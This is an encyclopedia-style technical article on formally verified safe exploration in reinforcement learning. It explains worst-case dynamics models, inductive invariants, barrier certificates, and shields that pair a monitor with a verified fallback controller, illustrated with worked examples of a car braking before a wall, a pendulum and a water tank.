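# Formally verified safe exploration in reinforcement learning with known dynamics

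## The problem of learning by trial without unsafe trials

Formally verified safe exploration trains a machine by trial and error while a mathematical proof rules out certain kinds of damage during training. It combines reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns "through trial-and-error interactions with a dynamic environment" (Kaelbling, Littman and Moore, *Reinforcement Learning*), with formal verification, which aims to prove that a program meets a precisely stated requirement. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) surveys formal verification for robotics. The combination works only where someone can state beforehand how the environment may respond to each action, even if only as a set of limits. The usual candidates are robots, vehicles and industrial plant, because a bad trial can cause damage there.

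### States, actions and the need to explore

A state is a description of the environment at one moment. At each step the agent observes the state and picks an action. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a number, the reward. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to pick an action in each state, which may involve chance. An episode is one run from a starting state to some end point, after which the environment resets. Learning means changing the policy, usually over many episodes, so that the total reward grows.

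Take a car driving straight at a wall. Its state is a position x and a speed v, and its action is an acceleration a between −1 and 1. One step changes the state like this:

x' = x + 0.1v

v' = v + 0.1a

The wall is at x = 10. Suppose each episode starts with the car at rest at x = 0, and the reward increases as the car gets closer to the wall. The best behaviour is then to drive up quickly and stop just short of the wall, so the most valuable states are right beside the worst ones.

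An untrained agent does not know which actions earn reward, so it has to try some. *An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience* (2023) illustrates this with a small grid that has a cliff along one edge. The agent receives a reward of 50 for reaching the goal, −100 for walking off the cliff, and −1 for every other step. It learns where the cliff is by falling off it. Since the shortest route to the goal runs along the edge, the agent has good reason to keep trying squares near the cliff.

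A mistake that is harmless in a simulator could destroy a gas turbine, the application Hans, Schneegaß and colleagues (2008) had in mind in *Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*. They pointed out that the standard exploration methods all include some random actions, and so always carry some chance of a damaging one. Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, describe state-of-the-art algorithms in much the same way, with agents that explore without restriction and will inevitably select potentially harmful actions. A larger penalty for damage doesn't solve this, because the agent learns from a penalty only after incurring it. Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2025), in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, add that an agent may still choose an unsafe action after it has stopped exploring and takes only the actions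 it currently estimates to be best.

### When the damage is already certain

The unsafe states are those the system must never enter. For the car, they are all states with x at or beyond 10.

Avoiding unsafe states takes more than rejecting actions that would put the car in the wall on the next step. Suppose the car is at x = 9.95 with v = 1. It hasn't hit the wall yet, but its next position will be 9.95 + 0.1 = 10.05 whatever action it takes. Full braking lowers the speed to 0.9, but this affects the position only one step later, when the car is already in the wall.

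*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) analyzes the same car in continuous time, with the same limits on acceleration. At distance d from the wall, the car can stop in time only if its speed is at most √(2d). For d = 0.05 this limit is about 0.32, so a car moving at speed 1 is going roughly three times too fast. The paper calls states beyond this limit inevitable collision states, while Könighofer and colleagues call them dangerous and Hans and colleagues call them supercritical.

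In a less familiar system, nobody would spot these states by eye. Hans and colleagues built a toy model of a gas turbine in which more fuel gives more power, but too much fuel sets off a "humming" that can wreck the machine. With fuel at 0.95 and humming at 1, the reward is about 3.6, close to the best possible, and damage begins only when the reward drops below −1. But each step multiplies the humming by twice the new fuel level, and the operator can cut fuel by only 0.05 a step. Even if the operator cuts fuel at every step, the humming passes 10 on the fifth step and the reward falls below −1. An agent that judged safety by its current reward would therefore enter such states without recognising the danger.

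### The worst-case model and the formal goal

Reasoning about such states in advance requires a description of everything that can happen. *Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning with Formally Verified Exploration* (Anderson, Verma and colleagues, 2020) provides one by pairing the environment's true dynamics P with a worst-case model P#. P assigns probabilities to the possible next states, and the agent need not know it. For a state s and an action a, P#(s, a) can be any set of states that contains every next state possible under P.

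From P# one can work out where a policy π might lead. Starting from a set of states S:

reach₁(π, S) = all states in P#(s, a), for every s in S and every action a that π might choose in s

reachᵢ₊₁(π, S) = reach₁(π, reachᵢ(π, S))

The reachable set of a policy π consists of the starting states and the states in reach₁, reach₂ and so on, computed from those starting states. The policy is safe, written Safe(π), if its reachable set contains no unsafe state.

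Under the policy that always accelerates fully, the car is at x = 9.90 with v = 4.5 after 45 steps and at x = 10.35 after 46, so the policy is unsafe. The policy that never accelerates is safe but useless, because its only reachable state is the car at rest at x = 0.

The words "might choose" in the definition cover every action with a nonzero probability. Suppose a policy keeps some small chance of every action in every state, as many exploration schemes do. It might then choose full acceleration 46 times in a row, so x = 10.35 is in the reachable set and the policy fails, however small the probability. Ordinary random exploration is therefore unsafe for the car by this standard, and something has to restrict it.

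Anderson and colleagues can now state the goal. Learning produces a sequence of policies π₀, π₁, …, πₘ. Write J(π) for the expected total cost of a policy, where cost is reward with the sign reversed and later costs count for less. The aim is:

Safe(πᵢ) for every i from 0 to m

πₘ = the policy with the lowest J(π) among all policies with Safe(π)

The first line makes this a safe exploration problem. An algorithm that crashed the car repeatedly before learning to drive flawlessly would satisfy the second line but violate the first. The first line also covers π₀, so someone must supply a safe policy before learning begins, though it can perform poorly. A practical algorithm may only approach the objective in the second line, but it must satisfy the first without exception.

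### Three different promises

Most research called "safe reinforcement learning" offers weaker guarantees than this. *Safe Learning in Robotics* (Brunke, Greeff and colleagues, 2021) sorts these guarantees into levels.

The weakest quantitative guarantee limits only an average. Each step the system spends in an unsafe state adds to a cost, and the expected total per episode must not exceed a limit. Constrained policy optimisation, a well-known algorithm, uses this kind of constraint. If the limit is 0.1 unsafe steps per episode, an agent that enters an unsafe state for one step in every tenth episode complies, even though it will be unsafe on a hundred steps over a thousand episodes. Early in training, the agent may not meet even this limit. Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022) note in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* that such methods can be unsafe during training, especially at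 the start.

A stronger guarantee is safety with high probability, which can apply to each time step or to a whole episode. Brunke and colleagues apply it to each time step. If each step is safe with probability 0.999 and the steps are independent, an episode of 1,000 steps has only about a 37% chance of passing without a violation. A guarantee for the whole episode is stronger, but it has to specify the episode's length because, as Könighofer and colleagues observe, an event with a very low chance at every moment will eventually happen if the system runs for long enough.

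*Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows how to choose a cost so that a limit on its average implies a limit on the probability of reaching an unsafe state. For an episode of T + 1 states and a tolerated risk δ, each unsafe state costs 1 − δ/(T+1) and each safe state costs −δ/(T+1), so the total cost is the number of unsafe states minus δ. If the expected total is at most zero, the expected number of unsafe states is at most δ, and so is the probability of reaching any. This is exact without discounting, which adds a small error. The converse is false. A policy that enters the unsafe region in 1% of episodes, but stays there for 50 steps each time, has an expected count of 0.5. It satisfies a 1% limit on probability but fails the cost test, which requires an expected count of at most 0.01.

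The third promise, Safe(π), is that no violation occurs in any case the worst-case model P# allows. It resembles safety with probability 1, a constraint that *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) treats as a separate problem. But safety with probability 1 is defined on the true dynamics P, which may be unknown, while Safe(π) is defined on P#, which is written down. Since P# contains everything that P can produce, worst-case safety implies safety with probability 1.

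Researchers differ on whether to insist on the third promise. Anderson and colleagues argue that in robotics even an improbable unsafe action can set off cascading failures that do serious human and financial harm. Könighofer and colleagues are more cautious. A delivery drone can't rule out a collision with another aircraft that flies erratically enough, and a method that treats improbable events like likely ones may forbid far too much. Krasowski and colleagues report that in practice engineers often weaken the requirement so that an unavoidable collision caused by somebody else doesn't count against the agent. That seems sensible, though the proof then no longer rules out every collision.

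### Why the third promise needs a model, and what kind

An agent can learn to keep its average constraint violation low from experience alone, by violating the constraint and adjusting its behavior. Krasowski and colleagues consider the main advantage of such methods to be that they need no explicit model. Many methods that guarantee a constraint probabilistically start from a given model, but such a guarantee can also come from data. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues use transitions sampled from earlier runs or a simulator to estimate a range for each unknown probability, and obtain a guarantee that holds with high confidence.

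Data alone cannot deliver the third promise. A million harmless trials don't rule out harm on the next one, and an agent can discover a fatal outcome by trial only by suffering it. Ruling out such outcomes requires knowledge from outside the data, whether from physics, engineering or an assumption that someone is prepared to defend. Methods that drop this requirement achieve a weaker result. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding*, Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues (2026) do without a complete model of the environment by learning to estimate the chance that a whole course of action will end safely. They report considerably safer training, but not training without violations.

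A "known environment" is therefore one for which P# is available and correct, even if nobody has an exact simulator. In the car example, P#(s, a) contains a single state because the two equations determine the next state exactly. If gusts of wind could change the speed by up to 0.01 per step, the set would contain every state with position x + 0.1v and a speed between v + 0.1a − 0.01 and v + 0.1a + 0.01. Defining this set wouldn't require knowing how often the wind blows. Anderson and colleagues built such models by hand for their ten test problems. Where the physics involved a sine or a cosine, they bounded the curve above and below with straight lines, which made the model less precise but the proofs feasible.

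The model can also leave out anything that doesn't affect safety. Könighofer and colleagues note that a drone's collision model can ignore the temperature and the drone's destination. So an agent with known dynamics still has things to learn. It doesn't know the rewards or which of the permitted outcomes are likely, and the best policy may be too hard to compute even when the safe ones can be computed.

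A model's bounds need to include everything the real system can do, because otherwise a safety proof based on the model does not apply to that system. Bounds so wide that any state can follow any other make the model certainly correct, but then no policy is safe under it.

### Where the idea came from

Control engineers were building safeguards around untrusted controllers long before anyone applied the idea to learning agents. *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) dates the Simplex architecture to about twenty years earlier. In Simplex, a controller too complicated to verify normally runs the system, while a simple, verified one stands by. Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, gives the rule for switching: reject any command that might lead to instability and accept all others. Sha's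 practical example is the Boeing 777, whose sophisticated flight software has a backup derived from the older, well-understood control laws of the 747.

The untrusted controller can also be a person. In May 2016 a student pilot in an F-16 passed out in a turn at nearly 9 g, and the aircraft dropped from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Hobbs and colleagues recount that an automatic system, which the air force had begun installing in 2014, detected the coming collision, rolled the wings level and pulled up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

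Reinforcement learning researchers adopted the idea in stages. In 2008, Hans and colleagues described a "backup policy" to lead a turbine out of critical states, but they expected to learn the test for danger from data, which provides no proof of safety. Computer scientists then developed shields for systems that respond continuously to their surroundings. A shield blocks a program's unsafe outputs as it runs. According to Könighofer and colleagues, the first work on shielded reinforcement learning appeared in 2018. Fulton and Platzer independently developed a related method based on theorem proving. Two years later, Anderson and colleagues wrote that such methods had so far handled only simple, finite sets of actions, which excludes the car's accelerator because it can take any value between −1 and 1.

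## Inductive invariants

Checking Safe(π) directly from its definition requires computing the set of states reachable in any number of steps. An inductive invariant reduces the problem to checking a single step.

### Three conditions and a short proof

Let g be a fixed controller, for example one that brakes. Anderson and colleagues define an inductive invariant for g as a set of states φ with these properties:

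1. φ contains every starting state.
2. φ contains no unsafe state.
3. reach₁(g, φ) lies inside φ. From any state in φ, every next state that P# allows under g is again in φ.

The proof of safety is an induction on the number of steps. The system starts in φ by condition 1. If it is in φ after t steps, it is also in φ after t + 1 steps by condition 3. So it is in φ after any number of steps, and by condition 2 it is never in an unsafe state. The proof doesn't depend on the probabilities of the outcomes.

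Conversely, if g is safe, its reachable set meets all three conditions, since a step from a reachable state leads to another reachable state. A controller is therefore safe exactly when an invariant exists. Failing to find one doesn't prove that the controller is unsafe, because the search may have missed an invariant that exists.

### An invariant for the car

An inductive invariant for the car has to relate its position to its speed. The set of all states with x below 10 meets the first two conditions but fails the third, for example when the car is at x = 9.95 with v = 1. A limit of x = 9 fails in the same way once the car is fast enough.

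One example controller brakes fully, a = −1, as long as v is at least 0.1, and applies a = −10v below that. The second rule brings the speed to exactly zero, whereas full braking from v = 0.05 would leave the car reversing at 0.05.

Suppose v lies between 0.1k and 0.1(k+1) for some whole number k. Under this controller the car travels one step at speed v, one at v − 0.1, and so on down to v − 0.1k, and then it stands still. Each step covers a tenth of the current speed, so the stopping distance is

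D(v) = 0.1[v + (v − 0.1) + … + (v − 0.1k)] = 0.1[(k+1)v − 0.1k(k+1)/2]

At v = 1 this gives 0.55. The continuous-time formula v²/2 gives 0.5, which is too short because the car travels through each step at the speed it had before that step's braking. A car at x = 9.5 with v = 1 is on the continuous-time limit, but in the step-by-step model it would stop at 10.05. An invariant proved for one model therefore has to be checked again before it is used for another.

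The invariant for the braking controller is

φ = all states with v ≥ 0 and x + D(v) < 10

The starting state, at rest at x = 0, is in φ because D(0) = 0. No unsafe state is in φ, because D(v) is never negative and so x must be below 10. For the third condition, take the first term out of the sum. What remains is the stopping distance from the next speed v', so D(v) = 0.1v + D(v'). Then

x' + D(v') = x + 0.1v + D(v') = x + D(v) < 10

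and v' is not negative, so the next state is in φ as well.

φ shows how early a collision becomes unavoidable. A car that accelerates fully from the start is still in φ after 31 steps, at x = 4.65 with v = 3.1, where x + D(v) = 9.61. One step later, it is at x = 4.96 with v = 3.2, and the sum is 10.24. A collision is now certain, although the car is less than halfway to the wall and won't hit it for another 14 steps, at step 46.

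D is a straight line on each speed interval of width 0.1, with slope 0.1(k+1), so the boundary of φ is a chain of straight segments. Because the slopes keep increasing, φ is also the set of states with v ≥ 0 that satisfy a list of linear inequalities:

x + 0.1(k+1)v < 10 + 0.005k(k+1), for k = 0, 1, 2, …

For positions from 0 upwards, the first 45 of them are enough. The controller is also piecewise linear, with one rule above v = 0.1 and another below it. This helps because computers can check linear conditions exactly and quickly.

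### Sets that are easy to confuse with an invariant

Hobbs and colleagues call the set of all states that aren't unsafe the constraint set, and reserve "safe set" for a part of it that the system never leaves. Other writers use "safe set" for either set. For the car, the constraint set is x < 10, and φ is a safe set in Hobbs and colleagues' sense.

The car starts at rest and the braking controller keeps it at rest, so the only state reachable under this controller is x = 0, v = 0. That single state is the smallest inductive invariant, but a shield built on it would forbid all driving. The invariant φ is useful because it also contains states that the braking controller would never enter by itself but from which it can still keep the car safe. A learning agent can explore these states, so a larger invariant is better for shielding.

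Unlike an inductive invariant, a control invariant set is not tied to a particular controller. In the classical version, described by Hashimoto, Kimura and colleagues (2026) in *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs*, from every state in the set some choice of actions keeps the system inside indefinitely. Their own version requires only that the system stay inside for N steps with probability at least 1 − ε. The largest control invariant set that avoids the unsafe states is the viability kernel, and no controller can keep the system safe indefinitely from a state outside it. For the car, the kernel consists of φ and all states in which the car is short of the wall and reversing. No other state belongs to it, because if v is at least 0 and x + D(v) is 10 or more, the car hits the wall even under full braking, and any other action takes it further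 forward.

The kernel is easy to find only because the car is simple. According to *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (2026), the computation needed to find it grows exponentially with the number of state variables. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) puts the time for a single solution at seconds to minutes, even for robots with only a few variables. *Robust Safety Filter Synthesis for Quaternion Attitude Dynamics* (2025) reduces the computation by fixing a controller first and finding an invariant for it. Such an invariant always lies inside the kernel, but it may exclude some states that a better controller could keep safe.

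### Barrier certificates

Many methods describe the invariant by a function B whose sign marks it. Lv, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair*, give conditions for a system whose controller takes it from s to s':

B(s) ≤ 0 for every starting state

B(s) > 0 for every unsafe state

B(s') ≤ λB(s) for every state s that is not unsafe

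Here λ is a constant between 0 and 1. A function B that meets the conditions is a barrier certificate, and the states with B(s) ≤ 0 form an inductive invariant because if B(s) ≤ 0, then λB(s) ≤ 0 and therefore B(s') ≤ 0.

For the car, B = x + D(v) − 10 works with λ = 1 on all states with v ≥ 0, since braking leaves x + D(v) unchanged. The only adjustment is that B = 0 must count as unsafe, because touching the wall is unsafe.

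The third line is stronger than closure because it also applies to states outside the invariant, and with λ = 1 it forbids B to rise anywhere. A safe controller can fail this condition for a particular B just because B rises for a step before falling. *k-Inductive Neural Barrier Certificates for Unknown Nonlinear Dynamics* (Wooding, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) relaxes the condition by letting B rise by at most ε per step for up to k − 1 steps, provided that after k steps B is no higher than it started and that every unsafe state has B above (k − 1)ε. The temporary rise then can't reach an unsafe state.

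This may allow a simpler function to serve as the certificate, which makes one easier to find. It doesn't make more systems provable in principle. *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (Alavi, Zamani and Jafarpour, 2026) states the standard result that a system is safe if and only if a certificate of this general kind exists, and that result already holds for k = 1.

### Finding an invariant automatically

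School mechanics was enough to find φ for the car. *An Inductive Synthesis Framework for Verifiable Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Magill and colleagues, 2019) automates the search for φ in harder systems. It starts with a neural network trained by ordinary reinforcement learning. Existing neural network verifiers could not effectively verify such controllers over unlimited time, so the framework looks for a much simpler controller that acts roughly like the network, and verifies that instead.

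One of their examples is a pendulum that the controller must keep upright. The state consists of the angle η and the angular velocity ω. Both start within 20 degrees (or degrees per second) of zero, and the state is unsafe once either reaches 90. The simple controller has the form θ₁η + θ₂ω. The algorithm chooses the two coefficients by shifting them slightly in a random direction and in the opposite one, simulating both versions, and moving towards the one that agrees better with the network. It applies a large penalty for entering an unsafe state. The resulting controller was −12.05η − 5.87ω.

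A solver then searches for a barrier certificate with λ = 1. The user supplies only its general form, a polynomial in η and ω with every term up to degree 4 and unknown coefficients. The solver looks for coefficients that let it write each condition in terms of sums of squares. A sum of squares can't be negative, so the condition holds everywhere. This formulation also makes the search a convex optimisation problem, which computers can solve efficiently.

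For the pendulum, Zhu and colleagues' method found an invariant much smaller than the permitted region. They presume that the pendulum can fall from the permitted states outside the invariant. That is probably true of many of these states, but the method may account for part of the gap, since another controller or a more expressive polynomial could have given a larger invariant.

If the solver finds no invariant, the algorithm picks one starting state, halves the region of starting states around it, and tries again with a new controller, repeating this until the region is small enough for a proof. It then looks for a starting state that no invariant covers yet and uses it as the counterexample for the next round.

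Their second example, the Duffing oscillator, needed two controllers. Its equations are ẋ = y and ẏ = −0.6y − x − x³ + a, where x and y are unrelated to the variables in the car example. The starting states have x between −2.5 and 2.5 and y between −2 and 2, and both variables must stay between −5 and 5. The first controller, 0.39x − 1.41y, came with an invariant that excludes the starting state (2.249, 2), where its polynomial is about 1,130, far above zero. The algorithm then found a second controller, 0.88x − 2.34y, whose polynomial is about −164 at that point. The second invariant excludes the corner (−2.5, 2), but the first includes it, and together they cover all the starting states.

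Wherever the first invariant holds, the combined program applies the first controller, which leads back into the first invariant. In the rest of the second invariant, it applies the second controller, which leads back into the second invariant. The union of the two invariants is therefore closed under the combined program, and it is an inductive invariant for that program even though neither invariant alone covers every initial state.

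Zhu and colleagues ran the method on 15 benchmarks with 2 to 18 variables and obtained a verified program for each, in between 41 seconds and about 20 minutes. They then used the program and its invariant as a shield for the trained network, over 1,000 simulated runs of 5,000 steps. The networks alone had no failures on seven benchmarks and between 8 and 371 on the other eight. The shield prevented all of them. A selection:

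| Benchmark | Variables | Failures, network alone | Interventions by the shield | Extra running time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DC motor | 3 | 0 | 0 | 2.03% |
| Pendulum, 23° limit | 2 | 60 | 65 | 9.65% |
| Cart-pole | 4 | 47 | 1,799 | 5.62% |
| Platoon of 8 cars | 16 | 40 | 1,080 | 6.05% |
| Oscillator with filter | 18 | 371 | 93,703 | 21.31% |

The last row, which is a different system from the Duffing oscillator, is the worst case. Its intervention rate was still only about 1.9%, and 74% of those interventions stopped a decision that was actually unsafe. Simple verified controllers of this kind seem to work well as shields but are mediocre on their own. On every benchmark, the verified program did worse alone than the shielded network. In the cart-pole task, where a cart balances a pole, it took 1,913 steps on average to settle, against 681 for the shielded network.

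The degree of the polynomial affects whether the solver finds an adequate invariant, how often the shield intervenes, and how much running time it adds. For the pendulum, the solver found no adequate invariant of degree 2 within two hours, but found one of degree 4 in 23 seconds. Degree 8 took hardly longer and cut interventions by about a quarter. For the platoon of 8 cars, degree 2 worked, but the solver timed out with degree 8. On a self-driving benchmark, going from degree 4 to degree 8 raised the extra running time from 7% to 27%, because the shield has to evaluate the polynomial at every step.

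The proof also has limits. The model advances in steps of 0.01 seconds by Euler's method, which holds the rate of change constant within each step, and for the pendulum it replaces non-polynomial functions with polynomial approximations. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that Euler's method can be poor for strongly nonlinear systems. Their model allows for bounded disturbances, which could absorb such errors, but they propose to estimate the bounds by fitting a normal distribution to data. Such an estimate is weaker than the guaranteed enclosure P# requires. The search is also not guaranteed to terminate.

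The main problem with using this method for safe exploration is that it needs a trained network, and nothing restrains that network while it trains. As Anderson and colleagues point out, a shield generated after training protects deployment but gives no guarantee during training. Exploration needs an invariant before the first trial, which can be harder to get. In a variant of the pendulum that limited the action to between −1 and 1, Zhu and colleagues tried many times to train a linear controller directly, with no network to imitate, and failed. With the network as a guide, they quickly found a verified one.

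### Neural and structured certificates

Later work replaced the polynomial with a neural network. *Infinite Time Horizon Safety of Bayesian Neural Networks* (2021) defines the invariant as the set of states where a learned function is at least zero, then uses a verifier to check whether this set meets the conditions for an invariant. Wooding and colleagues use a similar loop, in which a learner fits B to sampled states, a verifier searches the entire state space for violations, and any violation it finds is added to the samples for the next attempt. The safety guarantee depends only on the verifier's result, so the learner doesn't need to be trusted.

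Size remains the obstacle for general systems, but special structure can remove it. Alavi and colleagues study monotone systems, in which raising any state variable or input never lowers any variable at the next step. The car is monotone, since raising x, v or a never lowers x' or v'. If the unsafe set is also closed upwards, as x ≥ 10 is, a safe system always has a certificate that increases with every variable, such as x + D(v) − 10. A verifier can then divide the state space into cells and test finitely many boundary conditions, because the results at the extreme points also cover the points in between. Alavi and colleagues used this method to certify a network of oscillators with 13,659 state variables.

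Every certificate is proved for a specific set of unsafe states, so a new obstacle can invalidate it. Lv and colleagues repair the certificate, and if necessary the policy, only in a region around the obstacle. The repair succeeded in all their tests, on four benchmarks with five new obstacles, and took tens of seconds on average, while retraining from scratch failed in most cases.

### Proofs for a limited number of steps

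A weaker kind of proof shows only that reach₁ through reach_T contain no unsafe state. It needs no closed set, but it does not guarantee safety after step T.

The difference arises even for the car. Suppose gusts can change its speed by up to 0.01 per step, and the braking controller aims for speed zero at every step. In the worst case, every gust leaves the speed at 0.01, so the car moves forward by 0.001 per step and touches the wall at step 10,001. A proof for 10,000 steps succeeds even though no inductive invariant exists. Aiming for a speed of −0.01 fixes this. The speed after any gust then lies between −0.02 and 0, so the car never moves forward, and the states with x < 10 and v in that range form an inductive invariant.

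A search for an invariant can also fail for reasons unrelated to safety. In *Verifying Reinforcement Learning up to Infinity*, Bacci, Giacobbe and Parker (2021) verified networks trained to follow a car driving at a constant 28 metres per second. Their program encloses the states possible after each step and stops once a step adds nothing new. When it tracked the positions of both cars with octagon-shaped sets, it found no crash but never finished, because the cars kept reaching new positions. When it tracked the distance between the cars instead, it found invariants for 20 of 22 networks. Training episodes had lasted at most 1,000 steps, so these 20 networks stay safe for longer than any episode they trained on. With a small sensor error, the program found invariants for 5 of the 22, though the other 17 weren't necessarily unsafe.

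A proof for T steps is enough for training if no episode lasts longer than T steps and each one begins again from a starting state. The benchmarks of Anderson and colleagues use bounded properties of this kind. A T-step proof doesn't cover the reset between episodes or a deployed system that runs for longer than T steps.

A fallback controller may take over in the middle of an episode, and a proof that braking is safe for T steps from the start does not cover braking from wherever the agent has driven the car by step 300. Covering these cases requires a chain of sets φ₀, φ₁, …, φ_T. The first contains the starting states, none contains an unsafe state, and one step of the fallback controller from any state in φₜ leads into φₜ₊₁. As long as the agent's actions also lead from φₜ into φₜ₊₁, the fallback controller can take over safely at any step. An inductive invariant is the special case in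 which all the sets are the same.

A finite calculation can still establish safety for all time if the calculated trajectory ends in a safe invariant set. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* describes filters that plan a short backup trajectory into a small invariant set, so they do not need to compute a large one. In the windless car example, the states at rest short of the wall form such a set because the braking controller keeps a stationary car stationary. From x = 5 with v = 1, ten steps of braking bring the car to rest at 5.55, where it can stay indefinitely.

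## How a monitor and a fallback controller make an unverified network safe

The invariant φ proves that braking is safe. The agent, however, drives with a neural network f that changes after every update, and verifying f afresh each time would take too much computation. Anderson and colleagues instead verify only the fallback controller g, here the braking controller, and check the network's actions one at a time. Their combined policy h is:

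h(s) = f(s), if every state in P#(s, f(s)) lies in φ

h(s) = g(s), otherwise

The condition in the first line is the monitor.

### Safe for any network

Suppose the current state is in φ. If the monitor accepts f(s), every possible next state is in φ, because that is the condition it checks. If it rejects f(s), g acts, and every possible next state is again in φ, because φ is an inductive invariant for g. Since the system starts in φ and φ contains no unsafe state, h is safe.

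This argument uses no property of f. The network's weights can be random or change between steps, and if the network picks actions at random, the monitor tests each one. Updating f therefore leaves h safe, so training that changes only f satisfies Safe(πᵢ) for every i.

Suppose the car is at x = 9 with v = 1, and the network proposes a = 1. The next state would be x = 9.1 with v = 1.1, from which the stopping distance is 0.66. If the car braked from then on, it would stop at 9.76, short of the wall at 10, so the monitor accepts the action. At x = 9.3 with v = 1, the same action would move the stopping point to 9.4 + 0.66 = 10.06. The monitor rejects it, although the car would still be 0.6 short of the wall on the next step.

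If a network always outputs full acceleration, the monitor allows it for 31 steps, until one more would take the car out of φ. The monitor then rejects the action for the first time, and the car brakes. The car accelerates once more at v = 1.8, moves forward once more from rest at x = 9.98, and then stays at rest at x = 9.99. The shielded car parks almost perfectly, even though the network's policy is about the worst possible, because the reward and the danger lie in the same direction in this task. In general, the shield guarantees only that the car doesn't hit the wall.

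### What the proof relies on

The proof holds only if every episode starts inside φ, including after a reset, and P# is correct. If the brakes are weaker than modeled, a state in φ can still lead to a crash.

The monitor must also receive the exact state or allow for measurement error. Suppose the position reading can be off by 0.3 in either direction. A car that appears to be at x = 9 may really be at 9.3, where a = 1 is unsafe. The monitor must therefore add 0.3 to every reading, so it refuses a = 1 here, which it would accept with a perfect sensor. Krasowski and colleagues assume that the agent can observe the whole state with bounded precision, and a margin of this kind can account for that error.

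Finally, the monitor has to finish its check before the next action is due. A designer can make this requirement easier to meet by letting the fallback controller g act whenever the monitor runs late, so that only g has to be ready on time.

### Replacement, projection and masking

The combined policy h brakes whenever the monitor rejects an action, but a system could correct the action in other ways. Krasowski and colleagues found 47 works on provably safe reinforcement learning and sorted them by how they change the agent's actions. The rejected action at x = 9.3 can show how these methods differ, because every acceleration from −1 up to just under 0.4545 passes the monitor there.

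Action replacement swaps the agent's chosen action for a safe one, which need not be similar. If the braking controller supplies the replacement, the car executes a = −1. Another version picks a safe action at random, but the system must first compute which actions are currently safe. When there isn't enough time for this, a fallback controller is the only practical choice.

Action projection executes the safe action nearest to the proposed one, which is a ≈ 0.45 in this example. This requires solving an optimisation problem at every step. The problem is easy to solve when the action enters the equations of motion linearly and a barrier function supplies the constraint, though finding that function can be hard. Another approach searches for a sequence of actions that brings the system into a small invariant set. If the search fails at some step, the system continues with the last sequence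 found.

Action masking lets the agent choose only from safe actions. With a finite list of actions, the system tests each one and sets the probability of the unsafe ones to zero. For continuous actions, Krasowski and colleagues propose rescaling the agent's whole action range to fit the safe range. For the car, a network output of 1 would then become about 0.45, and an output of 0 would become about −0.27.

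Their version requires the two ranges to have the same centre, which doesn't suit the car. A range centred on 0 would have to run from −0.45 to 0.45, which excludes hard braking. At x = 9.44 with v = 1, only accelerations below −0.9 are safe, so no safe range centred on 0 exists.

All three corrections are equally safe because each executes only actions that keep every possible next state in φ. At least one such action, g(s), always exists. The corrections differ in which actions the agent gets to try, and therefore in what it learns.

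### Monitors from games on a finite model

The car's monitor came from an invariant worked out by hand. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) compute such an invariant automatically for systems with finitely many states and actions. One example is a water tank that holds 100 litres and must neither overflow nor run dry. Water flows out at 0 to 1 litre per second and, when the valve is open, flows in at 1 to 2 litres per second. To limit wear, the valve must stay open or closed for at least three seconds at a time.

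The method treats this as a game between the agent, which sets the valve, and an opponent, which picks the flows within their limits. Each of the game's 602 states records the water level and how recently the valve changed. The algorithm starts with the set of states that satisfy the requirements. It then repeatedly removes any state in which every available action could lead outside the set, until no such states remain. The remaining states form the winning region, from which the agent can stay safe whatever the opponent does. The shield permits an action only if every possible next state is in that region.

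For the tank, the shield prevents the valve from being opened when the level is above 93 litres. Three seconds of maximum inflow with no outflow adds 6 litres, which would bring a level of 93 to 99 and a level of 94 to 100. When the level is low, the shield keeps the valve open until it reaches 4 litres, because three seconds with the valve closed can drain 3 litres.

Like the drone's collision model, the finite model can omit whatever doesn't affect safety. In the Atari game *Seaquest*, the agent received only screen images, while the shield's inputs were the submarine's depth, its oxygen and the number of divers on board. The shielded agent never broke either safety rule and scored as well as the unshielded one. In a driving task, the shield's only input was which sides of the car were within 60 pixels of a wall. The shielded car never crashed, but the unshielded one was still crashing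 at the end of training. Computing a shield took two seconds or less in the grid, driving and tank examples.

These are small problems, and the computation the method needs grows quickly with the number of states. Dividing the car's position and speed into steps of 0.01 would give about 450,000 cells, and adding a second car with its own position and speed would raise that to about 200 billion. Larger cells reduce the count but make the shield stricter, because it must treat every state in a cell like the worst one. *RECREG* (2026) adds that designers often build such models pessimistically from prior knowledge, and concludes that classical shielding is reasonable only for known environments or simple safety requirements.

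### Monitors from proofs about physics

Fulton and Platzer, in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods*, avoid dividing the state space into cells. They describe the physics with differential equations and the controller as a program that may choose any of several actions. In a language called differential dynamic logic, the safety claim has this form:

init → [{ctrl; plant}*] safe

The claim is that if the system starts in a state satisfying init, and the controller and the physics then alternate any number of times, every state they reach satisfies safe. A person proves this using the theorem prover KeYmaera X, and the proof again depends on an invariant. The tool ModelPlex then turns the proved claim into arithmetic conditions that a computer can test while the system runs.

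Hunt, Fulton and colleagues (2021), in *Verifiably Safe Exploration for End-to-End Reinforcement Learning*, give such a condition for an object approaching an obstacle. At distance d and speed v, it may choose acceleration a if

2B(d − ε) > v² + (a + B)(aT² + 2Tv)

Here B is the strongest braking, T is the longest time between decisions, and ε is a margin for perception errors. The formula is true when the object can accelerate at a for the full time T, then brake at B, and still stop in time.

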